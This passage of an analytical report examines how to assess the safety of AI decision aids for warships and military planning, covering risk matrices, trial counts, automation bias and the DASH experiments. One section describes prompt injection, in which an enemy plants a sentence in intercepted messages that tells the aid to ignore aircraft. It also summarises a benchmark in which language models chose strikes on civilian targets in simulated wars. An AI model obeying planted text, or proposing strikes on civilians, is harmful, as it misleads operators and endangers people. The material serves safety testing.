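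Replacing all of a network's trained parameters with random numbers would make its labels worthless, but the code would not change and test coverage would still be complete. Coverage testing cannot distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, because everything the network has learned is in its parameters. Testers could instead use a more demanding measure and count how many of the network's units become active, but a network can activate every unit and still label an ally hostile.

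Decision trees are a partial exception. If developers convert a trained tree into code, each branch is a rule the model learned, so coverage tests will reach every rule, but someone still has to know the right answer at each branch.

Testing every input is also impractical. If each of the 17 attributes had only two possible values, there would be 131,072 combinations, which a computer could test in seconds. But with ten values each, there would be 10^17, which would take about 3,200 years at a million tests a second.

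In the Naval Postgraduate School report *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) trace the problem to the lack of a specification. Engineers normally verify software by comparing what it does with a description of what it should do. A machine-learning model has no such description, only a set of examples and an objective for training. They therefore expect AI to complicate analysis under MIL-STD-882E.

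In one medical example, researchers wanted to help hospital doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit, and one of their models learned that patients with asthma were at low risk. This was true of the data but medically wrong. Asthma patients had done well because the hospitals admitted them immediately, sometimes straight to critical care. An aid that sent them home would have removed the treatment that kept them safe. A code review would not have found the error, since the program fitted its data correctly. People noticed it because this model, unlike a more accurate neural network, used readable rules.

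A warship's data could mislead in a similar way. If crews always radioed a warning to aircraft on a certain route, and the aircraft always turned away, the recordings would show no attacks from that direction. A model might then learn that aircraft on the route are harmless. This is a good reason to follow the advice to consider simpler models, even if they are somewhat less accurate.

The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) similarly concludes that an auditor cannot judge a neural network's safety by reading the code, because the network's behaviour can depend on billions of parameters.

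### What can replace code analysis?

Some properties of a trained model can be proved mathematically. Kroll and Berzins describe methods that check whether a claim holds for every possible input. Researchers have used these methods on a small neural network for avoiding aircraft collisions, but they become impractical for large networks. Another technique scales better and can guarantee that small changes to an input will not change the output.

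On the warship, such a proof might show that changing an aircraft's measured speed by 1% never changes its label. This would rule out one kind of erratic behaviour, but the label could still be consistently wrong. Kroll and Berzins consider it harder to show that a model matches the real world, and they call for more research on this.

Developers can also measure errors on recorded cases, but they need to look beyond the average. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 tracks, of which 50 are damaged friendly aircraft. A classifier that gets all 50 wrong and everything else right has an accuracy of 99.5%. Kroll and Berzins recommend measuring results separately for each group that matters. Only someone who knows the domain can choose those groups, so a team that never thought of damaged friendly aircraft would miss the problem.

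Fixing the errors is also harder than in ordinary software, where a programmer can often correct one case without affecting the others. If developers retrain the classifier on damaged aircraft, its labels for other aircraft may change too, so they have to repeat the earlier tests.

Berzins summarised the same Naval Postgraduate School project in *Weapon Systems Safety When Deploying AI Technology* (2021) and judged that safety assessment for systems with AI was "not sufficient for Navy needs". Because Nagy represented the project's sponsor, this judgement is not fully independent support for Nagy's study, though it is consistent with the more detailed reasoning in Kroll and Berzins.

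Nagy later developed tasks for trained models. Nagy's 2022 slides, *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems*, set out an "AI Level of Rigor" with 14 tasks across five stages, of which four to nine apply at each stage. Nagy was also leading a joint effort to turn this kind of work into standards. The Pentagon has since published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, 2025).

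### Does reducing autonomy solve the problem?

In 2021, Nagy and Sivapragasam argued that until better analysis techniques exist, designers should make the model less important to safety by reducing either the severity of the possible mishap or the software's control over it. For a function that could cause a Catastrophic mishap, the best they can achieve is control category 3, which gives index 2 and does not require code analysis.

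This changes the programme's work but not the model. On the warship, the classifier would mislabel damaged allies as often as before. The ship becomes safer only if the flight-plan check, the interlock or some other safeguard catches the mistakes. A programme that wins an argument over the category but doesn't build effective safeguards saves money without reducing risk.

Index 2 also requires a design analysis, which raises much the same difficulty. The study's table of stakeholder concerns includes the question of what architecture, design or code analysis means when even the developer has a limited understanding of the network.

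With a decision aid, a person already makes the formal decision, so there may be little autonomy left to remove. Kroll and Berzins warn that human supervisors of automated systems are often ineffective. They also describe how leaving the decision to a human can weaken scrutiny of the software. In their example, a hospital can use a tool that predicts sepsis in intensive care without a separate approval process because a doctor makes the final judgement, even though the tool changes what the doctor decides. A navy could make the same mistake by treating an aid as low-risk because an officer makes the final decision.

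The advice is stronger when the checks are conventional hardware or software, which Nagy and Sivapragasam's third recommendation also allows. Kroll and Berzins similarly want the larger system to detect the model's faults and have a backup, with evidence that both the detection and the backup work. A second neural network would be a weaker check than it appears. The National Academies note that an input crafted to fool one network often fools others that do a similar job, even if they learned from different data.

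Reducing autonomy is therefore a sensible interim measure for a programme that builds and tests independent safeguards. But it leaves the original gap open, because it adds nothing to what is known about how the model will behave.

### How do language-model aids fail?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, based on patterns in a very large collection of writing. Military staffs could use one to summarise reports or draft courses of action. Thunderforge, a US programme that began in March 2025, is developing language-model tools to draft operational plans and orders.

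Some companies have demonstrated all-purpose assistants that identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, suggest courses of action and send commands to uncrewed vehicles. These assistants are harder to analyse than a classifier, which can only choose from a fixed list of labels. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, warn that operators will use such an assistant for tasks that nobody has tested. They recommend restricting it to a defined set of tasks. Functional hazard analysis needs the same restriction, because analysts cannot examine how each function might fail if the list of functions is open-ended.

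For the warship, the main failures and some possible tests are:

| Failure | Example | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The aid reports three unanswered radio calls, but the crew made only one | Compare each statement with the source messages |
| Varying answer | On identical data, the aid recommends waiting and then recommends engaging | Repeat the same scenario many times |
| Manipulated input | A sentence planted by the enemy makes the aid describe an attacker as friendly | Plant similar text in test messages |
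| Supplier update | A new version ranks the same options differently | Rerun all the tests before crews use it |

**Invented facts**, often called hallucinations, are hard to notice because they look like correct answers. The National Academies note that a false statement can come with a confident tone, numbers and supporting explanations. The model may get a fact about the world wrong, or it may fail to account for information it was given. Testers can check for the second kind of error fairly easily because they have the source messages.

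An invented fact can also make another error more convincing. If a classifier wrongly labels an aircraft hostile and a language model then generates a false report that the aircraft ignored three radio calls, the operator seems to have two pieces of evidence that it is hostile. The operator has only 40 seconds to discover that the report is false.

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it usually selects each word partly at random, favouring the likelier ones. Developers can set it to select the likeliest word every time, which makes the answers more repeatable but not more accurate. A small change in the question may still produce a different recommendation.

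One good answer is therefore weak evidence. If an aid makes a serious error in one run out of six, it has a 40% chance of completing five runs without one. Even 30 clean runs are consistent with an error rate of nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 clean runs.

**Manipulated inputs** affect image and radar classifiers as well as language models. The National Academies describe input changes that people cannot perceive but that greatly alter a network's output. Berzins found no adequate defence in 2021, when a single software toolbox already contained 50 ways of creating such inputs. Training a model on manipulated examples makes it more robust but does not protect it against every new kind of manipulation.

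Language models give an attacker a simpler route, because they receive both instructions and information as text. An enemy who expects an aid to read intercepted messages could put a sentence in one telling the aid to disregard a group of aircraft. Peacetime messages used for testing would probably contain no such attempts. Berzins makes a related criticism of risk analysis in general, that it usually treats the probability of an unwanted event as constant even though hostile action is far more likely in war.

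### The "Red Lines and Grey Zones" benchmark

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested what language models choose to attack in a simulated war. He ran 90 simulations, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six anonymous countries in a 14-turn air conflict set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

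On each turn, every country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30. Half were strikes, with five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as ports and power facilities, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. A strike on a civilian target appears to violate the principle of distinction, the law-of-war rule that forces must distinguish civilians from combatants. Dual-use strikes may be lawful but require a careful assessment of the harm to civilians.

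| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 were the only pair of models with a statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes. The models did not differ significantly in dual-use strikes. The region made no significant difference to civilian strikes, so the variation between runs of the same model probably came mostly from chance and from how each crisis developed.

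Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use target an expected number of deaths, which he estimated by averaging the deaths in three past attacks. The values ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that stopped after a few turns would have missed much of this increase.

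Six countries taking up to three actions each per turn can take at most 252 actions over 14 turns. Civilian strikes were therefore at least 1.4% of the actions by LLaMA-3.1 and 0.4% of those by Gemini-2.5. A staff might ask a planning aid for hundreds of suggestions during a campaign, so even these rates could lead to suggestions to strike civilians.

The rates should not be applied directly to a military aid. The models played the role of governments, and nobody reviewed their choices. They were also general-purpose versions without military training. Drinkall acknowledges that filling half the list with strikes may have encouraged aggression. He had no human players for comparison, so the results don't show whether officers would have done better. Newer models have since replaced all three.

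Drinkall's method is more useful than the exact figures. It runs each scenario repeatedly, over many turns, and counts the worst choices separately from the average. Drinkall contrasts this with single-question tests. In one such test, Mavi and colleagues (2025) gave models unlawful targeting orders and recorded whether they refused. A model could pass that test and still propose a strike on a hospital late in a long crisis without being told to.

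### When the supplier changes the model

In the same benchmark scenarios, LLaMA-3.1 chose almost four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini-2.5. If a supplier's update replaced one model with the other inside a planning aid, the aid's advice could become much more dangerous, or much safer, while its screen and name stayed the same.

Suppliers do change the model behind a product while keeping the product's name. The National Academies report that GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, began in 2021 with a model derived from GPT-3, moved to GPT-4 in November 2023 and added other models from late 2024. These changes usually improve the product for programmers, but they also mean that a safety team's earlier test results apply to software that is no longer in use.

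A newer model may score better on general tests and still do worse on the cases that matter on a warship. A navy could require a fixed version in its contract and decide when to change it. It would then keep the known faults for longer, but crews would not end up with an untested model mid-deployment. If the safety case depends on 3,000 clean runs, the navy has to repeat them for each new version it accepts.

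## How far can the risk scores be trusted?

A programme that cannot fix every failure has to decide which to fix first. Cruz and colleagues scored each failure mode for risk, then gave each scenario an overall score. The scenario involving distrusted missile-defence advice was rated Moderate, while those involving a ship facing a drone swarm and decision aids that disagreed were both rated High.

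### Scores from judgement

Cruz and colleagues used the Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which the military branches apply to security and privacy risks in their information systems. It sets out a process but does not give the likelihood of specific failures, such as an aid misreading a drone swarm. Because the aids were hypothetical, the team called the risks "unquantifiable" and rated them from experience. They recommended quantitative analysis once real aids exist.

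The team rated each failure mode on five levels of likelihood and five levels of impact, and used a matrix to convert each pair of ratings into Low, Moderate or High risk. Some of the likelihood ratings rest on circular reasoning. In the missile-defence scenario, the team rated a late recommendation as unlikely because the aid "will still make a timely decision", which assumes that the failure does not happen. In the airfield scenario, they rated the strategic aid's inability to handle disagreement as highly likely because, in that scenario, nobody had programmed the aid to handle it. That rating doesn't show how often real aids would have the fault.

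The team also sometimes gave the same failure different likelihoods. They rated the missile-defence aid's failure to update an expired recommendation as low likelihood when the hazard was a slow response, but medium when the hazard was an interceptor hitting at the wrong place or time. They did not show why the failure would be more common in the second case, though the consequences might differ. Their summary tables also list the aid's late recommendation as both Low and High risk, although it is only Low in the detailed assessment.

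Cruz and colleagues say they averaged the risks to get each scenario's overall score. If Low, Moderate and High count as 1, 2 and 3, the averages are about 2.1 for missile defence, 2.2 for the ship and 2.6 for the airfield. The nearest labels are Moderate, Moderate and High, so the ship's score should have been Moderate. Using different numbers for the labels would not change this, because the ship's one Low, five Moderate and three High failures always average closer to Moderate than to High.

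Averaging is the wrong way to combine the risk scores. If the team had added ten trivial failures to the ship's list, its average would have fallen even though the ship was no safer. An average can also hide the worst outcome, and here the scenario with a probable nuclear warhead received the lowest overall score of the three.

### A final matrix that contradicts the text

The conclusions chapter rates the three underlying problems again, twice in words and once in a matrix. The ratings do not agree:

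| Problem | Earlier passage | Later passage | Severity in the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators distrust the aid | Medium likelihood, minor impact | Probability 2, severity 4 | 2 |
| Poor training data | Medium likelihood, severe impact | Probability 3, severity 4 | 3 |
| Bias, as in the disagreeing aids | Low probability, serious consequences | Probability 4, severity 4 | 4 |

The severities in the matrix are 2, 3 and 4, which the later passage gives as probabilities. The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the axes when drawing the matrix.

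Severity and likelihood are easy to swap when both are ordinal scores, which are ranks without units, because a 4 looks equally plausible on either axis. If the team had estimated deaths and yearly frequencies, a severity of "once in 50 years" would have looked wrong immediately. Multiplying the ranks would hide the swap, because 2 × 4 and 4 × 2 are both 8, even though a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance need different remedies.

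Swapped axes do not explain the contradiction over the disagreeing aids, since "low" and "medium-high" both describe probability. Three steps on a five-level scale can be a large difference. In MIL-STD-882E's example ranges, three steps can separate a mishap probability below one in a million from one of at least one in 100.

The earlier passage may be about how often two aids would disagree, and the later one about how often a disagreement would cause harm, but the team does not define the event precisely enough to tell. The scores are therefore better read as a record of what worried five experienced people than as a ranking that a programme could use to divide its budget.

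### What a risk matrix loses

More careful scoring would remove the contradictions, but not the problems with the matrix itself. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. He also found that matrices can give very different risks the same rating, rate a smaller risk above a larger one, and mislead managers about where to spend money. Two users can give the same risk opposite ratings because they have to interpret the categories.

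Very different risks can receive the same score. Cruz and colleagues rated both user error and a network attack on the aid as Moderate. They expected user error to be very common but minor, "because the AI will be making the recommendations", and a network attack to be fairly unlikely but critical, since an enemy could take control of the countermeasures. Someone who saw only the rating would not know that user error called for better training, or that a network attack could lose a battle.

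The Department of Defense matrix has the same limitation. Its Medium level covers both a Frequent hazard with Negligible harm and an Improbable hazard that could kill someone. It also rates both one death and 200 deaths as Catastrophic. Suppose the warship has a two-in-a-million chance of shooting down an allied aircraft with a crew of two, and a 900-in-a-million chance of shooting down an airliner with 200 people on board. Under the standard's example probability ranges, both mishaps are Remote, so both risks are Serious, but the expected number of deaths is 45,000 times higher for the airliner.

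A risk matrix can give the smaller risk the higher score. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example from Cox and others that uses MIL-STD-882C, an earlier edition of the standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks are rated Frequent. The first machine's leak is rated Negligible in severity and scores Medium, while the second's is rated at least Marginal and scores High. But the first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. With the same categories, the current matrix would rate them Medium and Serious, so the order would still be wrong.

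An analyst could avoid this result by treating the constant drip as a single leak of 52.5 pounds a week. That is reasonable, but the score then depends on how analysts divide up events. A navy could likewise score each false label separately or score the classifier's tendency to mislabel damaged aircraft over a whole deployment.

Cox's most serious criticism is that a risk matrix can rank hazards worse than a coin toss would when their probability falls as their severity rises. Suppose both are measured from 0 to 1, each axis is split into low and high at 0.5, and the two values for every hazard add up to 0.75. The matrix rates a hazard Low if both values are low and Medium if one is high. A hazard with severity 0.6 and probability 0.15 is rated Medium, and its expected harm (severity times probability) is 0.09. A hazard with severity 0.35 and probability 0.4 is rated Low, but its expected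 harm is 0.14. Under these assumptions, every Medium hazard has a lower expected harm than every Low one.

The pattern is plausible for weapons. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) point out in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* that risk management itself tends to produce it, because people work hardest to make the worst events rare.

### Priority numbers in FMEA

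FMEA teams calculate a risk priority number by multiplying ranks for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, typically from 1 to 10. Krisper objects that multiplication has no defined meaning for ranks. A severity of 10 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 5, just as a runner who finishes second has not taken twice as long as the winner. The severity scale also ranges from annoyances to safety failures, as if these differed only in degree.

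On the warship, a false "hostile" label might score 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 4 for detection, which multiply to 80. A flickering display might score 4, 7 and 3, which multiply to 84. The team would then fix the display first, even though the false label could get an allied crew killed.

Even the direction of the scale can change how the same hazards rank. For example, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 5 is worst, hazard A scores 5 for probability and 1 for severity, and hazard B scores 3 for both. Their products are 5 and 9, so B ranks as worse. If the scale is reversed so that 1 is worst, A scores 1 and 5, and B still scores 3 and 3. The products are still 5 and 9, but the lowest product now marks the greatest risk, so A ranks as worse.

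*Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a summary of a 2013 conference paper in the oil-industry journal JPT, reports that five of 30 papers using matrices used descending scores and the rest used ascending ones. The researchers also found that small changes in category boundaries could greatly alter the ranking.

Krisper's other objection is that easier detection lowers the priority number without making the hazard less severe. This is less convincing in general, because detecting a fault does reduce the risk if someone can act in time. But it applies to decision aids when a team overestimates how many errors the operator will catch. Suppose the team lowers the false label's detection score from 8 to 2 because it expects an operator to notice the error. The priority number falls by three-quarters, even though an operator with 40 seconds and no independent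 information may catch very few of the errors.

### Why defenders keep the matrix

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, accepts Cox's points but argues that they matter mainly when people use a matrix alone. In his view, a matrix is meant to get a group talking and to separate urgent risks from minor ones. A hazard in the top ten needs attention, and whether it ranks third or fourth is unlikely to matter. Talbot is a practitioner who helped build a risk-assessment product that he promotes in the article, so he has an interest in the method, but his argument is reasonable.

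His most useful advice is to describe each risk by its consequence, the asset in danger, the source and the event. A team following it would replace "poor training data" with "an allied crew dies because a classifier, trained without examples of damaged friendly aircraft, labels their damaged aircraft hostile." Two teams given that description would at least be scoring the same risk, which the Cruz conclusions do not ensure.

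Talbot goes too far when he says that adding the ranks or multiplying them gives the same practical result. Hazards A and B above tie at 6 if analysts add their ranks, but score 5 and 9 if they multiply.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation (-0.81), the condition Cox had warned about. The "low" category covered a 1,000-fold range of risk, but the matrix ranked none of the real infections in the wrong order. Ranking errors appeared only after the researchers added invented cases. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them. The researchers assigned the severity values by judgement, so their comparison is not wholly objective, but it suggests that a mathematical flaw does not always cause a practical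 error.

Evidence that matrices help is also thin. The research summarised in JPT found no published study showing that matrices improve risk-management decisions. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people, in which a matrix was not always better than a short text. People understood the matrix better when the labels on its axes grew as the risks did, for example 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. The participants were members of the public judging flood risks, so officers might do better. Still, the letters A to E in MIL-STD-882E do not show that, in the standard's example, Remote covers a 1,000-fold range and Occasional only a tenfold one.

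*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) proposes a framework for weather warnings that lets forecasters evaluate their matrices consistently. A weather service can check its forecasts against the actual weather every day, but a navy has far fewer engagements to learn from, so it would have to rely mostly on trials.

Krisper would replace risk matrices with numerical ranges and simulations, which is better when the numbers come from evidence. For a decision aid, that evidence depends largely on how many trials the developers can run.

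### How many trials would show one in a million?

Suppose testers run an aid n times and see no failures. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be 1%. To support a claimed failure rate of one in a million, testers need about three million clean trials, or about 4.7 million trials in total if they see one failure.

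MIL-STD-882E classes a hazard as Improbable when its probability is below roughly one in a million, which lowers a potentially fatal risk from Serious to Medium. If that limit applies to the ship's whole service life, and the ship will meet 1,000 allied aircraft in that time, the rate for each aircraft has to be about one in a billion. Confirming that rate by testing the whole chain from label to missile would take three billion trials.

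Three million live trials would take more than 8,000 years at one a day. A computer can simulate that many, but the trials must represent the situations the aid will face. If developers replay 1,000 recordings 3,000 times each, they have three million runs but evidence about only 1,000 situations.

Independent safeguards make the target more realistic. If the classifier mislabels one allied aircraft in 1,000, and an interlock fails to block one wrongful shot in 1,000, both fail for one allied aircraft in a million. Testers could check each rate with about 3,000 trials without a failure, but they would also need evidence that the two failures are independent.

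### When most "hostile" labels are wrong

A measured error rate can be accurate and still give a false impression of the danger. Suppose an aid detects 95% of hostile tracks and wrongly labels 2% of the others hostile. It watches 1,000 tracks, of which ten are hostile. On average, the results are:

| | Labelled hostile | Not labelled hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
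| Not hostile | 19.8 | 970.2 | 990 |
| Total | 29.3 | 970.7 | 1,000 |

Only about 32% of the "hostile" labels are right (9.5 of 29.3). Although the aid is correct on 98% of all tracks, an operator who approved every engagement it recommended would attack about two harmless aircraft for each enemy aircraft.

As with the 95% score on the warship's screen, the share of "hostile" labels that are right depends on how many tracks are actually hostile. If half the tracks were hostile, 98% of the labels would be right. If only one in 1,000 were hostile, fewer than 5% of the labels would be right. To make 90% of the labels right with ten hostile tracks in 1,000, developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1% without missing more attackers.

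People find this kind of calculation hard. Talbot cites a 1998 study in which most medical professionals misjudged what a positive HIV test meant for a man at low risk. One such man in 10,000 was infected, and the test was 99.99% accurate for both infected and uninfected men. Among 10,000 of these men, there would be about one true positive and one false positive, so a man who tests positive has about a 50% chance of being infected, though many people answer 99.99%. Talbot recommends giving counts of people instead of percentages. An aid could do the same by showing "about one in three alerts like this is a real attack", if someone keeps the figure up to date for the local traffic.

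### An enemy who adapts

Both calculations assume that future cases will resemble past ones. That may be reasonable for a display fault, since its frequency does not depend on whether the enemy knows about it. It is much less reasonable for attacks, because the enemy chooses when, where and how to make them.

Suppose a classifier misses 1% of missiles from the north and 10% from the south. A test with equal numbers from each direction gives an average miss rate of 5.5%. If developers then cut the northern rate to 0.1%, the average falls to 5.05% and the risk score may improve. But the worst rate matters more than the average against an enemy who knows the weakness, because that enemy will most likely attack from the south, where the classifier still misses 10% of missiles.

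An enemy can even use a decision aid's past experience to mislead it, as in the drone-swarm scenario. After 300 harmless visits, the 3/n rule would put the chance that the next swarm is hostile at no more than 1%. That bound is valid only if each swarm is an independent draw from the same source. If the enemy sent all 300 to build up the ship's confidence, the estimate would have fallen with each visit as the attack drew nearer, and the next swarm could be certain to be armed.

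Cruz and colleagues describe a related problem, concept drift, in which the relationship between a model's inputs and the correct outputs changes over time. In their example, a model recognises missiles flying over an enemy's known test range but does not recognise that a real attack could start there. They recommend monitoring the aid continuously after fielding. Monitoring works well for gradual changes, such as new airline routes, but it may not reveal a sudden change of tactics until an attack has succeeded.

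In rating hostile action, they mainly considered the defences. They rated a leak of training data as unlikely because many protections would be in place, and a network attack as fairly unlikely because most of the aids would not connect to the internet. Those are good reasons to expect a casual intruder to fail, but a state with years to prepare might find an insider or another route.

The enemy has limited freedom to exploit the aid's weaknesses. It may not know what they are, and probing for them uses up drones and can reveal its plans. Testers can therefore still learn something useful by measuring failure rates separately for each tactic, such as the share of attackers the aid misses under a particular kind of jamming. Those rates don't show how often the enemy will use each tactic. Intelligence officers have to estimate that, and the answer may change within a week.

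## Does human approval make the advice safe?

Safety analyses often count the operator's approval as an independent check and multiply the aid's failure rate by the operator's. The result then depends on how often operators catch the aid's mistakes, which programmes seldom measure.

Suppose an aid gives 1,000 recommendations and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors stops 18 and approves two. Under time pressure, the same reviewer might catch only 30%, stopping six and approving 14. A person reviews every recommendation in both cases, but seven times as many errors get through in the second.

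The share of errors caught is not enough to judge a reviewer, because rejecting more advice of every kind will also catch more errors. These four invented reviewers see the same 1,000 recommendations:

| Reviewer | Wrong advice approved (of 20) | Good advice rejected (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful: catches 90% of errors, rejects 1% of good advice | 2 | About 10 |
| Hurried: catches 30% of errors, rejects 1% of good advice | 14 | About 10 |
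| Distrustful: catches 90% of errors, rejects 30% of good advice | 2 | 294 |
| Tosses a coin | 10 | 490 |

Flipping a coin to accept or reject the advice catches more errors than the hurried reviewer does, even though the flip uses no information about the aircraft. The distrustful reviewer catches as many errors as the careful one, but rejects so many sound warnings that the ship might be lost.

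The multiplication also assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to catch every error. Suppose ten of the 20 errors come from a display fault that the operator can spot on the raw radar picture, and the other ten come from misleading radar data that also appears in the raw picture. An operator who catches 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second catches ten of the 20. Testers who tried only display faults would have reported a 90% catch rate.

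### Vincennes and Patriot

On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats, the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes mistook the approaching airliner Iran Air Flight 655 for an F-14 fighter and shot it down with missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral Fogarty's team, which the Secretary of Defense approved with modifications.

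The airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor. The ship's Aegis combat system gave the crew the plane's altitude, speed and bearing, but they misread the data and concluded that it was descending at the speed of a fighter. Fogarty wrote that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

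The accident is therefore a poor example of people trusting a machine too much. The system's data were correct, but the crew interpreting them believed the opposite and made a fatal decision. Cruz and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes the accident to overconfidence in the combat system and a poor interface. The official findings fit the interface explanation better.

The captain relied on other officers for some of the data, and investigators faulted one of them for not adequately verifying what he passed on, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. If the captain knows only what the officer tells him, his approval adds little protection against the officer's mistake, and an analyst who counted them as two checks would overstate the protection.

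A second ship nearby, the USS Sides, could have provided a better check. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, a secondary account and weaker evidence than the inquiry, reports that the crew of the Sides judged the aircraft non-hostile only seconds before the Vincennes fired. If so, their independent assessment was correct but came too late to help.

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 fit automation bias better. In March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the battery's identification signal, so the crew fired, killing both airmen. In findings published in 2004, the UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry said the crew had about a minute to decide and had trained more on generic threats than on recognising false alarms. The battery's communications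 equipment had not yet arrived, which limited its access to the wider air picture. The board thought if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance in 2005. It described the system's operation as largely automatic and found that crews had learned to trust the software. It also considered such a design necessary against heavy missile attacks. Simply telling crews to trust the system less would therefore have created its own danger, because the habit that led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew could have saved a base in a war with such attacks.

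### Who is most likely to trust the machine?

Accidents show that a failure can happen but not how common it is. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied this question in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a pre-registered experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, some with advice from a human analyst or an AI system.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly more inclined to avoid the algorithm's advice. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge, then levelled off among those who knew the most. A one-day introduction to an aid might therefore take a navy's crews from distrusting it to trusting it too much.

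The participants were members of the public, and nobody's life depended on their answers. Trained officers might check more carefully, or they might check less after years of working with reliable equipment. The experiment is good evidence that both errors occur and that background matters, but its percentages should not go into the warship's fault tree.

### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

Evidence from military operators comes from a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software teams build prototype aids, and battle managers try them in simulated fights. A follow-up called MASH combined several aids in one process. The published results are striking, though mostly about speed:

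| Experiment | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible against a target or other object | Decisions seven times faster with the aids | Three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, 2025 | Match weapons to targets | People: three plans in about 16 minutes. Software: ten in about 8 seconds | Official accounts differ |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generate courses of action | People: about 19 minutes. Software: under a minute | People: 48% viable. Best tool: 97% |
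| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks together | One operator's team completed five or six taskings in the time it had needed for one | No error rate published |

The first result may partly reflect practice. AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, reports that battle managers worked without the tools first and then faced similar scenarios with them. Giving half the crews the tools first would separate the effect of practice from the effect of the tools.

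Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the machine's plans in DASH 2 "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) points out that such errors are harder for people to catch. Henley reports in the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, that the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true if people made a similar number of mistakes. Henley adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

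The volume of advice is a greater problem for human approval. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours to check one tool's output. If 30% were invalid, the reviewer would have to reject about 1,800 solutions. In practice, operators would look at the few solutions that the software ranked highest, so the ranking would determine what they reviewed.

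*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official account of DASH 3, reports 97% for the best of several tools and 48% for typical human performance. This comparison may overstate the machine's advantage, since the best of several human crews might also have scored well above the average. Neither figure measures how well a person and a tool perform together.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, gave further caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put participants under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people forgot parts of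 it under pressure. The company with the 97% score had also put all the data into a form its software could use, whereas data on an enemy's new weapon would not arrive already formatted.

Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. The DASH 3 simulation did not fully include weather, which had caused the subtle errors in DASH 2. The organisers introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand.

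The Air Force measured its own experiments. Its 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on operators' performance and workload in DASH 2, and most of the published figures come from public-affairs articles or the officers running the project. The service has a stake in the result, though that doesn't make the figures wrong. The accounts also omit the share of invalid machine recommendations that operators caught, which is the most important figure for judging human approval.

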